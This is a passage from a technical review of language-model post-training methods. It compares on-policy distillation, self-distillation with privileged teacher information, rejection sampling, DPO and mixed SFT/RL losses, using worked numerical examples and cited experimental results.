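This preparation, called a warm-up or cold start, is the most common remedy for a mismatch between student and teacher. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 200,000 mathematics responses and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on them before OPD. The prepared student started OPD with a higher overlap than the unprepared one and stayed ahead throughout. But it had also trained on far more of the teacher's responses, so some of its lead may have come from SFT alone.

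*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* separates the two effects better. Hong and colleagues varied how many SFT passes a 1.5-billion-parameter student made over its teacher's solutions before OPD. With one to four passes, accuracy on MATH before OPD stayed between 45.7% and 47.1%. After 100 OPD updates, however, accuracy ranged from 45.9% with the fewest passes to 56.2% with the most, so the additional SFT mainly helped the student learn from OPD.

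More SFT before OPD helps only up to a point. In experiments by Acikgoz and colleagues, accuracy after OPD rose from 30.9% with 25 warm-up steps to about 35% with 75 to 150, then stopped improving. The gains ended near the point where the loss on held-out SFT data first levelled off, so developers can use that loss to decide when to stop SFT.

The source of the warm-up text matters more than whether its answers are right. *Simple-OPD* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared warm-up on reasoning from the student's OPD teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with warm-up on reasoning from the much stronger GPT-5.5. The teacher's text steadily improved the student, and the advantage lasted through OPD. The GPT-5.5 text barely changed the student's score, and OPD afterwards did little better than with no warm-up. Wrong solutions from the teacher worked about as well as correct ones, with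 final scores between 35.2 and 36.5 for both, but final answers without reasoning worked much worse.

Gudibande and colleagues counted it as a failure of SFT when a student copied a stronger model's style but not its accuracy. Before OPD, however, the student seems to need mostly the teacher's style of reasoning, because that style leads it to write text that the teacher can grade well.

A warm-up adds less when the student and teacher already match. When both had been through Qwen's own post-training, the method that Wu and colleagues recommend raised the mathematics average only from 38.3 to 39.7. The method uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, because ordinary SFT damaged the student's other skills.

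*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies how to teach models the contents of documents, provides some evidence from outside mathematics. Starting OPD from an SFT model raised question-answering scores by 0.08 to 0.13 on scales from 0 to 1. In some settings, though, OPD did not significantly improve on the SFT model, so SFT may account for much of the gain.

NVIDIA tested a warm-up at a much larger scale while training Nemotron 3 Ultra. It had developed the student and the specialist teachers in parallel, and many teachers had their own SFT data. Combining them directly gave poor results, so NVIDIA first gave the student a very light round of SFT on data from the teachers' training.

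| Benchmark | Student before | OPD without warm-up | OPD with warm-up | Teacher | Share of gap closed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal (professional work tasks) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 31% and 86% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 10% and 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 11% and 17% |

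The warm-up made a large difference on the two agent benchmarks and almost none on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA explains that the agent teachers differed from the student mostly in how they chose among actions the student could already take, such as when to call a tool. A little SFT was enough to put the student's attempts in a form these teachers could grade. The reasoning teacher's advantage came from its own extensive SFT and RL, which included training on reasoning by DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student had not been trained on. If the student rarely writes such reasoning, OPD has few examples of it to reinforce.

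This is a hypothesis, but it is plausible because the reasoning teacher's extra SFT alone used 40 billion tokens. It also qualifies the second condition that Li and colleagues propose. A teacher needs something new to offer, but OPD can transfer it only if the student already sometimes produces something like it. NVIDIA suggests handling larger differences by giving the student and teachers the same SFT before the teachers specialise, or by having the finished specialists write SFT data for the student. It hasn't systematically tested either approach.

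## Self-distillation: the model as its own teacher

OPD needs a teacher that is compatible with the student and can teach it something new, and a developer may not have one. On-policy self-distillation uses the student as its own teacher by adding extra information to the teacher's prompt, such as a reference solution, a demonstration or an error message. Researchers call this privileged information because the finished model won't have it when it answers users. The student writes its response without the privileged information, and the teacher then grades the response with the usual OPD loss. Because the teacher and student are the same model, they share a tokenizer and reason in much the same way.

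### Grading a failed tool call

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a user asks for Friday's forecast in Oslo. The model calls a weather tool with the city "Oslo" and the day "Friday". The tool returns an error, because it accepts only dates written like 2026-01-31. One training step then runs as follows:

1. The program stores the failed call and the student's probabilities at each token.
2. It builds a second prompt from the user's question, the error message and an instruction to solve the original question correctly.
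3. It places the failed call after this prompt and runs the same model over it. The model writes nothing new and only returns its next-token probabilities.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities, under the original prompt, towards the informed ones.

| Token in the failed call | Student | Same model with the error text | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the weather tool | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
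| "Oslo" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| "Friday" | 0.80 | 0.04 | −3.00 |
| Closing bracket | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

Only "Friday" gets a large penalty. Suppose the student gave "2026" a probability of 0.15 there and the informed copy gives it 0.93. With a reverse KL over the whole vocabulary, the update lowers the logit of "Friday" by 0.68 times the step size and raises the logit of "2026" by 0.60 times the step size. GRPO would have given every token in the failed call the same negative advantage, including the tokens for the correct tool and city.

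### Solutions, demonstrations and error messages

Three papers from January 2026 established the method, each with a different source of information.

| Method | Extra information | Teacher's weights | Which family's data it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSD (Zhao and colleagues) | A worked solution | Fixed at the start | SFT |
| SDFT (Shenfeld and colleagues) | A demonstration or a source text | A slow-moving average of the student's | SFT |
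| SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues) | Error messages and the student's own successes | A slow-moving average, or a mix with the starting model | RL |

All three are forms of OPD. A developer with finished examples could use OPSD or SDFT instead of SFT, and a developer with a test environment could use SDPO instead of RL.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gave the teacher full solutions to mathematics problems. Their loss is a forward KL that caps the contribution of each vocabulary item so that stylistic tokens don't dominate. With Qwen3-4B, the method matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks while generating between an eighth and a quarter as many tokens. Its rollouts could stop at 2,048 tokens, whereas GRPO's ran to as many as 16,384. The method's advantage over GRPO was small at 1.7 billion parameters and larger at 4 and 8 billion, probably because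 larger models make better use of a solution in the prompt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* points out that some of the reported scores come from the best checkpoint of a run. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, for example, reached 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best but finished training at 41.1%.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used the same kind of data as SFT, mainly to add skills without losing old ones. On a tool-use benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks on its own and 100% when its prompt included a demonstration of each task. The model could have scored 100% by copying the demonstrations, so they read 50 of its reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them. With demonstrations, the model also stayed closer to the original model than an SFT model did (0.68 nats versus 1.26).

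They connect the method to RL by rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current model π as the reference, to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with a demonstration in its prompt approximates π*. Under this assumption, the log-ratio is the OPD advantage, and self-distillation becomes RL with a reward inferred from the demonstration. The quality of that reward depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion.

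The method can also teach facts. The group trained a model on about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's original training data ended. On questions about the articles, SFT reached 80% accuracy and SDFT reached 89%. On questions that depended on the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, SFT scored 80% and SDFT 98%.

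In another experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers without reasoning. SFT cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a third, because it trained the model to answer without reasoning. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the responses by only about 9%. But they found it hard to turn a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does with SDFT. The student models also sometimes opened with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, which they had copied from the informed teacher. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely stopped this.

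In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) worked with programming problems, where failed code produces error messages. The teacher's prompt includes these messages and, if another rollout for the same problem succeeded, that rollout's solution. Training Qwen3-8B on 131 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Training and evaluation used the same problems, with only half of the tests available during training, so the result doesn't measure performance on new problems. The comparison with GRPO is still fair because both methods trained under the same conditions.

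Varying the teacher's information showed that errors and solutions complement each other.

| In the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| A successful solution by the student | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt as part of the prompt | 44.5% |

Showing the teacher the failed attempt in advance biased it towards repeating that attempt. The choice of teacher weights mattered even more. A teacher that always used the student's latest weights reached only 36.1% before training diverged, while a fixed teacher reached 48.8% and one that used a slow-moving average of the student's weights reached 49.3%.

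When the only feedback is whether an answer is right, SDPO can still use successful rollouts as the extra information. It averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology with both models tested. Small models benefited less, as with the other two methods, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues also state that SDPO's advantage values, unlike GRPO's, are a biased estimate of what would raise the reward.

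### What an informed teacher rewards

The bias comes from the teacher's extra information, written here as c. When student and teacher share the same weights, the advantage is

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more likely c makes the token, not how much the token would help a model that lacks c.

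If the teacher's prompt in the weather example contained the final answer, "−3 °C", instead of the error message, the teacher would grade stating the temperature immediately above calling the tool. A student trained on those grades would learn to guess temperatures instead of looking them up. The error message carries less of this risk, because the student can learn the tool's date format from it and use that format in later calls.

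*One Symptom, Three Levers* takes a similar criterion from robotics: the teacher can safely have extra information if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have later. In one driving experiment, the teacher had an exact map of the scene, while the student had only a camera. The student could still learn from the teacher because the camera image shows where the other cars are.

In mathematics, self-distillation may lead the student to stop checking its work. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answer 100 problems with different amounts of help, and counted how often it used ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

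| Help in the prompt | Share correct | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its private reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution, including that reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then used SFT to train the model on 800 correct responses written without help and, separately, on 800 written with the full solution in view. The first set left its AIME 2024 score nearly unchanged, at 51.0% compared with 54.8% before, while the second cut it to 20.2%. SDPO with full solutions also lowered the score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Removing the private reasoning from the teacher's prompt reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

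These runs changed length and content as well as the expressions of uncertainty. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tried to isolate the effect of these expressions by training two Qwen models on their own correct reasoning, written with such expressions suppressed. One model's AIME 2024 score fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the other's fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to two and four problems, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

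Hübotter and colleagues had treated shorter reasoning as a benefit. In their chemistry example, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong answer, whereas the SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of tasks. A short, confident routine works well on a narrow set of similar questions, but unfamiliar mathematics problems require the model to detect when an approach isn't working. This explanation fits both sets of results and suggests that testing only on the training domain would miss the damage.

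### Fewer ways to solve a problem

Using the student's own successes as extra information causes a different bias. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* shows that it can make common solutions more common even when rarer ones are just as good. Suppose a student solves a problem by method A 80% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and both always work. The teacher's prompt includes one of these successes, chosen at random, and the teacher uses that method 95% of the time. The policy with the lowest average reverse KL to these teachers uses A about 85% of the time. If the process repeats with new samples, the share climbs to about 92%. Ideal RL would keep the 80/20 split, because both methods earn the same reward.

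An average score can hide this loss. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites a run in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's single-attempt accuracy from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

### Is less information safer?

Giving the teacher only the final answer limits its extra information, but experiments from September 2026 suggest that self-distillation can still hurt performance. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), answer-only teachers lowered average scores by 3.7 to 5.0 points across five model settings. Responses became 6% to 15% longer, so lost deliberation can't fully explain the lower scores.

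*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) shows one failure more clearly, using a task that required arithmetic in base 9. The teacher's hint gave the correct base-9 result but no working, so the teacher had to produce the steps itself. Fewer than 4% of the calculations by teacher or student were in base 9. The teacher wrote the training text in these runs, but a teacher that can't do the intermediate steps would also grade them poorly.

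Giving the teacher the method seems to help the student more than giving it the answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes an experiment in which a larger model taught a smaller one with different hints. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the student scored 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0 when it had no hint, and 71.3 when it had an outline of the steps without the calculations. The review also cites a self-distillation experiment in which a critique that corrected only the student's wrong steps beat a reference solution by 5.3 points. The reference solution changed the teacher's grades at every token, including those that were already right.

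Two papers from November 2026 question whether the correct answer is what helps. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) argues that the teacher can learn from unchecked solutions, and compares the method with SFT on the same texts. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues that the extra information mainly switches a way of thinking on or off. Both ideas are consistent with the earlier finding that wrong solutions from a teacher can warm up a student about as well as correct ones. They would also explain why a well-informed teacher can do harm, if the extra information switches on a way of thinking that works only when the answer is visible.

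### Following the teacher selectively

Several remedies keep the reference solution but limit its influence. *DemoPSD* (2026) compares the model's predictions with and without the extra information at each token, and where they disagree strongly, it moves the target back towards the student's own prediction. This assumes that strong disagreement comes from a leaked answer, but it can also come from a real mistake. In the failed tool call, the largest disagreement was at "Friday", the one token that needed correcting. *One Symptom, Three Levers* nevertheless reports that DemoPSD outperformed both GRPO and SDPO, so leaks may be the more common cause of strong disagreement.

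Another method in that review, AR-OPD, uses two informed teachers. One has the first half of the reasoning without the answer, and the other has everything. The target adds only 60% of the difference between them:

$$q = q_{\text{half}} + 0.6\,(q_{\text{full}} - q_{\text{half}})$$

If the half-informed teacher gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the fully informed one gives it 0.90, the target is 0.58. Training on this target reduced the number of shortcuts in the student's reasoning by more than 20%. Purified OPSD instead estimates the leak by running a teacher that has the answer but not the problem, then removes that part of the signal.

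ATESD, described in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026), changes how much information the teacher sees during training. It always shows the teacher the final answer and learns how much of the preceding reasoning to reveal. The reported gains are 1.0 to 2.3 points on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small compared with the losses Kim and colleagues measured.

### Use by developers

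Developers who report using "self-distillation" may instead mean training several specialists from one checkpoint and distilling them into a student that starts from the same checkpoint. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They list DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as models trained this way with OPD, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as one trained this way with SFT. Those teachers have different weights from the student, so the list isn't evidence that developers use teachers with privileged information.

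In August 2026, *One Symptom, Three Levers* answered the question of whether to use that method in production with "No, not naively". Nearly all the studies it reviewed were less than six months old, and most used models from a single family with at most a few billion parameters.

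## Borderline methods and losses that mix imitation with reward

SFT, RL and OPD differ in where the trajectory comes from, what judges it, and how often. Some common methods fit two families by these criteria, and others combine training signals from two families in a single run.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the student answers each prompt several times, a grader picks out the correct answers, and the student trains on those with the SFT loss. The code is ordinary SFT code, but on fresh samples the method is RL. Suppose the student writes N responses to a prompt, and r_i is 1 if response i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Adding up the SFT gradients of the correct responses and dividing by N gives

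$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the sampled policy gradient with no baseline. Discarding a wrong response has the same effect as multiplying its gradient by zero.

The earlier student, which answers "5 + 2 × 3" correctly 25% of the time, shows the match in numbers.

| Opening | Share of all answers | Share of correct answers | Average SFT push on its logit | Average RL push |
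|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| "First" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| "2" | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

The SFT pushes are four times as large because SFT averages over only the correct answers, which are a quarter of the total. For a single prompt, this only changes the step size. Across prompts it matters more, because keeping the same number of correct answers for every prompt gives hard prompts more weight than plain RL would.

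The equality holds for only one update. Suppose the student keeps training on the same correct answers until its openings have the same distribution as theirs, and nothing after the opening changes. It now opens with "2" 60% of the time and succeeds 53% of the time. SFT on those answers no longer changes the opening, but RL on fresh rollouts would still raise the logit of "2" by 0.13, because answers that open with "2" still succeed more often than the student's average answer.

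A short inequality shows what SFT on old samples does instead. Any positive number u is at least 1 + log u, with equality only at u = 1. Taking u as the ratio between a response's current probability and its probability when the student wrote it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[r\,\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[r\log\pi_\theta] + \text{constant}$$

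The right-hand side is the SFT objective on the correct responses. It has the same value and slope as the RL objective at the first update, and falls below it as the model changes. Jiang and colleagues' iw-SFT method tightens this bound with importance weights. If a correct response has become four times as likely since the student generated it, the exact policy gradient weights it four times as heavily as SFT does.

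It is therefore unclear whether the trajectory counts as the current model's own output. The survey by Zhao and colleagues classifies text replayed from earlier policies as off-policy. By that rule, each round begins as RL and moves towards SFT as updates make the model differ from the policy that generated the samples.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The pairs usually come from a fixed dataset and the student generates nothing during training, so a DPO run looks like supervised learning. But its loss comes from the penalised RL objective. It uses the same rearranged formula as self-distillation, with the reward equal to β log(π*/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Putting the difference into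 the Bradley–Terry model of preferences gives

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. There is no separate reward model.

At the start of training, the student equals the reference model, so the difference is zero. With β at 0.1, the first update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, each with a weight of 0.05. If the student had just generated both responses, a GRPO update with a group of two would have the same direction, apart from its correction for length.

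The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the student becomes less likely to write the preferred response. For example, if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, the difference rises by 0.07 and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which may be worse than either. RL would sample and grade those responses, but training on a fixed dataset does not. Jiang and colleagues describe a variant that adds an SFT loss to DPO to limit this over-optimisation.

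It is unclear what judges the text in DPO, because human preferences supply the signal, as in RLHF, but no grader scores what the student currently writes. The usual form is off-policy with a sparse signal, a combination that none of the three families covers. The same loss becomes on-policy if people or a model rank pairs that the student has just written.

### Stored probabilities and learned imitation rewards

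Training on a teacher's stored token probabilities gives a signal as dense as OPD's, and in both methods the signal comes from a teacher model. But the teacher also generated the prefixes, so the student trains on trajectories it did not generate, as in SFT.

That question is harder to answer if the student wrote the stored responses before training began. The teacher then scores the student's own mistakes, but these become more outdated as the student changes. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that distilling on such stored responses is often better than generating new ones.

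*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses teachers that provide only text. It trains a second model, the discriminator, to score the teacher's responses above the student's. Unusually, the discriminator scores responses only on how closely they resemble the teacher's. RL then trains the student to raise its score, and the discriminator keeps training as the student changes. Despite the paper's title, this method is closer to RL than to OPD as defined here, because the student gets one score per response instead of a target for each token.

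Delta-OPD, which *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies, also derives a reward from a teacher. It compares the teacher after RL with the same teacher before RL and rewards tokens that RL made more likely. Each token's score is the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models, which by the formula behind DPO estimates the reward that the teacher's RL optimised. The student can learn what RL changed without having to match the teacher overall, so some variants use a weak teacher to train a stronger student.

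### One formula for SFT and RL

In *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) write the gradients of many post-training methods in one form:

$$\text{grad} = \mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\hat{A}\;\nabla\pi_\theta$$

| Part | What it does | In SFT | In GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation mask, 𝟙_stable | Turns off updates that could destabilise training | Always on | Off where clipping applies |
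| Reference policy, π_ref | Gives more weight to less likely tokens | The current student | The model that wrote the rollout |
| Advantage estimate, Â | Sets the size and sign of the update | Always 1 | Reward relative to the group |
| Likelihood gradient, ∇π_θ | Gives the direction that makes the text more likely | Same | Same |

The reference policy here is only a denominator and is unrelated to the frozen model in a KL penalty. When the denominator is the current student, the last two factors of the SFT gradient combine into ∇log π.

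Lv and colleagues start from one objective, the average reward minus a penalty for failing to imitate the demonstrations:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r] - \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where π_β is the writer of the demonstrations and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Its gradient is the policy gradient plus μ times the SFT gradient. The formula thus shows that one training program can handle both signals, and that many named methods differ only in a weight or a mask. OPD would fit too, with the teacher's log-ratio as the advantage.

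But the four factors leave out who wrote the text, which is the main difference between SFT and RL. In SFT, the denominator is the current student's probability, even though someone else wrote the data. The formula also doesn't show whether a grader or a good teacher is available, or how noisy the estimate will be.

Lv and colleagues conclude that the imitation and reward signals can train a model together "without intrinsic conflict". Their algebra doesn't establish this, because any two goals can be added into one objective, even if they conflict. For example, if the student already solves a problem every time in its own way, the GRPO advantage is zero, but the SFT term still pushes the student towards the demonstration's wording.

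### Demonstrations inside an RL run

LUFFY, from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* by Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), places a teacher's response among the student's rollouts. For each mathematics problem, the group contains seven attempts by the student and one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average of all eight, without division by the standard deviation. If the student fails every time, the average is 0.125, so the teacher's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failed attempt gets −0.125, whereas ordinary GRPO would get no learning signal from the problem. If the student succeeds every time, all the advantages are zero and the student stops imitating the teacher's solution.

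The usual correction for training on another model's text divides the student's probability by the teacher's. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, which avoids running the teacher and lets the two models use different tokenizers. But each token's update then shrinks as the student's probability for it falls, so the student mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely and learns little from unlikely ones. Their method, LUFFY, therefore replaces the probability p with p/(p + 0.1), which strengthens the updates on unlikely tokens.

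CHORD, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, mixes the two losses directly:

$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight μ starts high and declines during training. SFT followed by RL is the special case in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. CHORD also multiplies each demonstration token's SFT loss by p(1 − p), where p is the student's probability for that token. This factor is largest when p is 0.5.

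The two methods treat unfamiliar tokens in opposite ways. The table gives the push on a demonstration token's logit, before the advantage or μ scales it.

| Student's probability for the token | SFT | LUFFY without its correction for rare tokens | LUFFY | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
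| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Yan and colleagues want the student to learn rare tokens because doing so may give it skills it lacks, while Zhang and colleagues worry that such tokens disrupt skills it already has. When Zhang's team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its accuracy first fell, then rose above the starting level, then fell again as the model overfitted. The difference in starting models may explain part of the disagreement, since LUFFY's main experiments began with a base model, which had fewer established behaviors to lose.

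HPT, the method that Lv and colleagues built on their formula, chooses either RL or SFT for each problem instead of blending the two signals. The student attempts each problem eight times. If its success rate is above a threshold, it trains on its attempts with RL, and otherwise it trains on a demonstration with SFT. For Qwen models the threshold was zero, so the student trained on the demonstration only when all eight attempts failed. For Llama the threshold was two correct answers out of eight.

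### A faulty baseline

These methods compete with a simple staged recipe, SFT followed by RL. In the HPT experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the staged recipe averaged 46.5 on six mathematics benchmarks, LUFFY 49.8 and HPT 52.7. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that bugs in popular training software had weakened the SFT baselines in several of these comparisons.

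The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit in memory. Training programs often split a batch into smaller pieces and add up their gradients. With one memory-saving option on, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimiser. The second bug averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. If one piece had 100 response tokens and another had 900, each token in the shorter piece counted nine times as much. Fixing both bugs raised an SFT model's average on another set of six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0, and fixing the DeepSpeed bug alone raised it to 53.4. The mixed methods ran on different software without the DeepSpeed bug, so the bug made them look better in comparison with SFT.

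| Method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average in the HPT paper | Average in the correction |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.5 | 52.2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 49.8 | 50.1 as published, 46.3 when rerun |
| HPT | 52.7 | 52.7 as published |

The two staged results differ by 10.5 points, more than HPT's 6.2-point lead in its own paper. The corrected recipe beat SRFT, which scored 53.2, the best of the five published mixtures in the comparison. With the RL stage cut from 500 steps to 50, the recipe still scored 55.6 and used less compute than LUFFY, so longer training doesn't explain the result. With Llama-3.1-8B, the staged recipe scored 43.7 on five benchmarks, compared with a reported 21.5 for HPT, the best mixture on that model.

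The correction may not apply to HPT, whose paper doesn't describe its SFT set-up in enough detail to confirm that it had the same bugs. SRFT still scored higher than the staged recipe on three tests of science and general knowledge, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues didn't rerun CHORD, whose paper reports that it beat SFT followed by RL when starting from an instruction-tuned model. Nor did anyone test a mixture that starts from a properly trained SFT model, which might do better than either approach alone. But for base models learning mathematics, the published results no longer support replacing the staged recipe with a mixture.

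### Adding a teacher's grades to the reward

Distillation and RL are easier to combine when both use the student's rollouts, because their advantages can be added at each token. *KDRL* (2025) combines GRPO with a reverse KL towards a teacher and reports better results than GRPO or several forms of distillation. It also tests ways of reducing the teacher's influence, such as lowering the KL term's weight over time.

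The weight matters because the two signals can have opposite signs. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, and one of those two opens with "5" before recovering. GRPO gives the opening an advantage of +1.73, while the earlier teacher gives it −2.30. With a teacher weight of 1, the total is −0.57 and the opening becomes less likely. With a weight of 0.5, the total is +0.58 and it becomes more likely. The teacher's signal is the better guide here because "5" rarely leads to a correct answer, but the reward would be the better guide if the teacher's penalty reflected only a difference in style.

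*Pistis Technical Report* (2026) treats this opposition as useful, because the teacher keeps the student's outputs varied while the reward narrows them. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) checks the teacher on each prompt and uses only OPD if the teacher passes and only GRPO if it fails, so there is no weight to choose. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) weights each token the teacher suggests by how much it would change the student's expected reward. It proves that this weighting raises the average reward, whereas plain distillation can raise or lower it.

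Distilled RL, from *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), multiplies the teacher and reward signals instead of adding them. For each token in a correct rollout, it takes the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. It caps extreme ratios, rescales them so that their geometric mean is 1, and multiplies each token's advantage by the result. If three tokens have ratios of 2, 0.5 and 0.125, the rescaled weights are 4, 1 and 0.25, so an advantage of +1.73 becomes +6.92, +1.73 and +0.43. Because the weights are always positive, they can shift credit between tokens but can't turn a reward into a penalty.

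Wrong rollouts keep their ordinary GRPO advantages, because multiplying a negative advantage by the teacher's ratio would penalise the teacher's preferred tokens most. Applying the ratio to wrong rollouts as well lowered the 4-billion-parameter student's average by 8.8 points.

| Student | OPD | GRPO | OPD and GRPO losses added | Distilled RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.97 | 57.40 | 56.38 | 58.96 |
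| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.81 | 44.76 | 44.89 | 46.50 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 35.27 | 36.86 | 36.54 | 40.00 |

These are averages over ten mathematics benchmarks. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by GRPO. Adding the losses scored lower than GRPO alone for two of the three students. Distilled RL scored highest for all three, and Qwen3-4B almost equalled its teacher's 58.98.

*GIFT* (2026) argues that methods that only reweight the RL gradient can't add an update direction the gradient lacks. When all of a student's rollouts fail, for example, there is no GRPO gradient to reweight. *DiffGate* (2026) instead gives the teacher the most weight on these groups of failed rollouts. In the Distilled RL experiments, however, the share of prompts on which every rollout failed fell quickly and stayed lower than with OPD or GRPO. Learning from problems it could solve seems to have helped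 the student with those it couldn't.

### Withdrawing the teacher

GAD-RL reduces the teacher's influence as the student's reward rises. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced it for models that transcribe images of pages. These models tend to correct spelling mistakes they should copy. The teacher is a version of the student's base model fine-tuned for transcription, and its prompt contains the correct text instead of the image.

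Even this well-informed teacher became less useful as training went on. Wang, Huang and colleagues had it grade a student at several points during GRPO training and counted how often it pushed clearly in the right or wrong direction on tokens in misspelled words. The ratio of helpful to harmful pushes fell from 12.6 at the start to 0.11 at the end, when the student copied 98% of the misspelled words correctly. By then the student made few errors, so most of the remaining disagreements were on tokens it already had right.

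GAD-RL therefore switches distillation off for any prompt on which at least one rollout earns a reward of 0.95 or more. On other prompts, the teacher's weight declines as the average reward rises, and only 1.8% of it remains at an average of 0.9. GRPO continues throughout.

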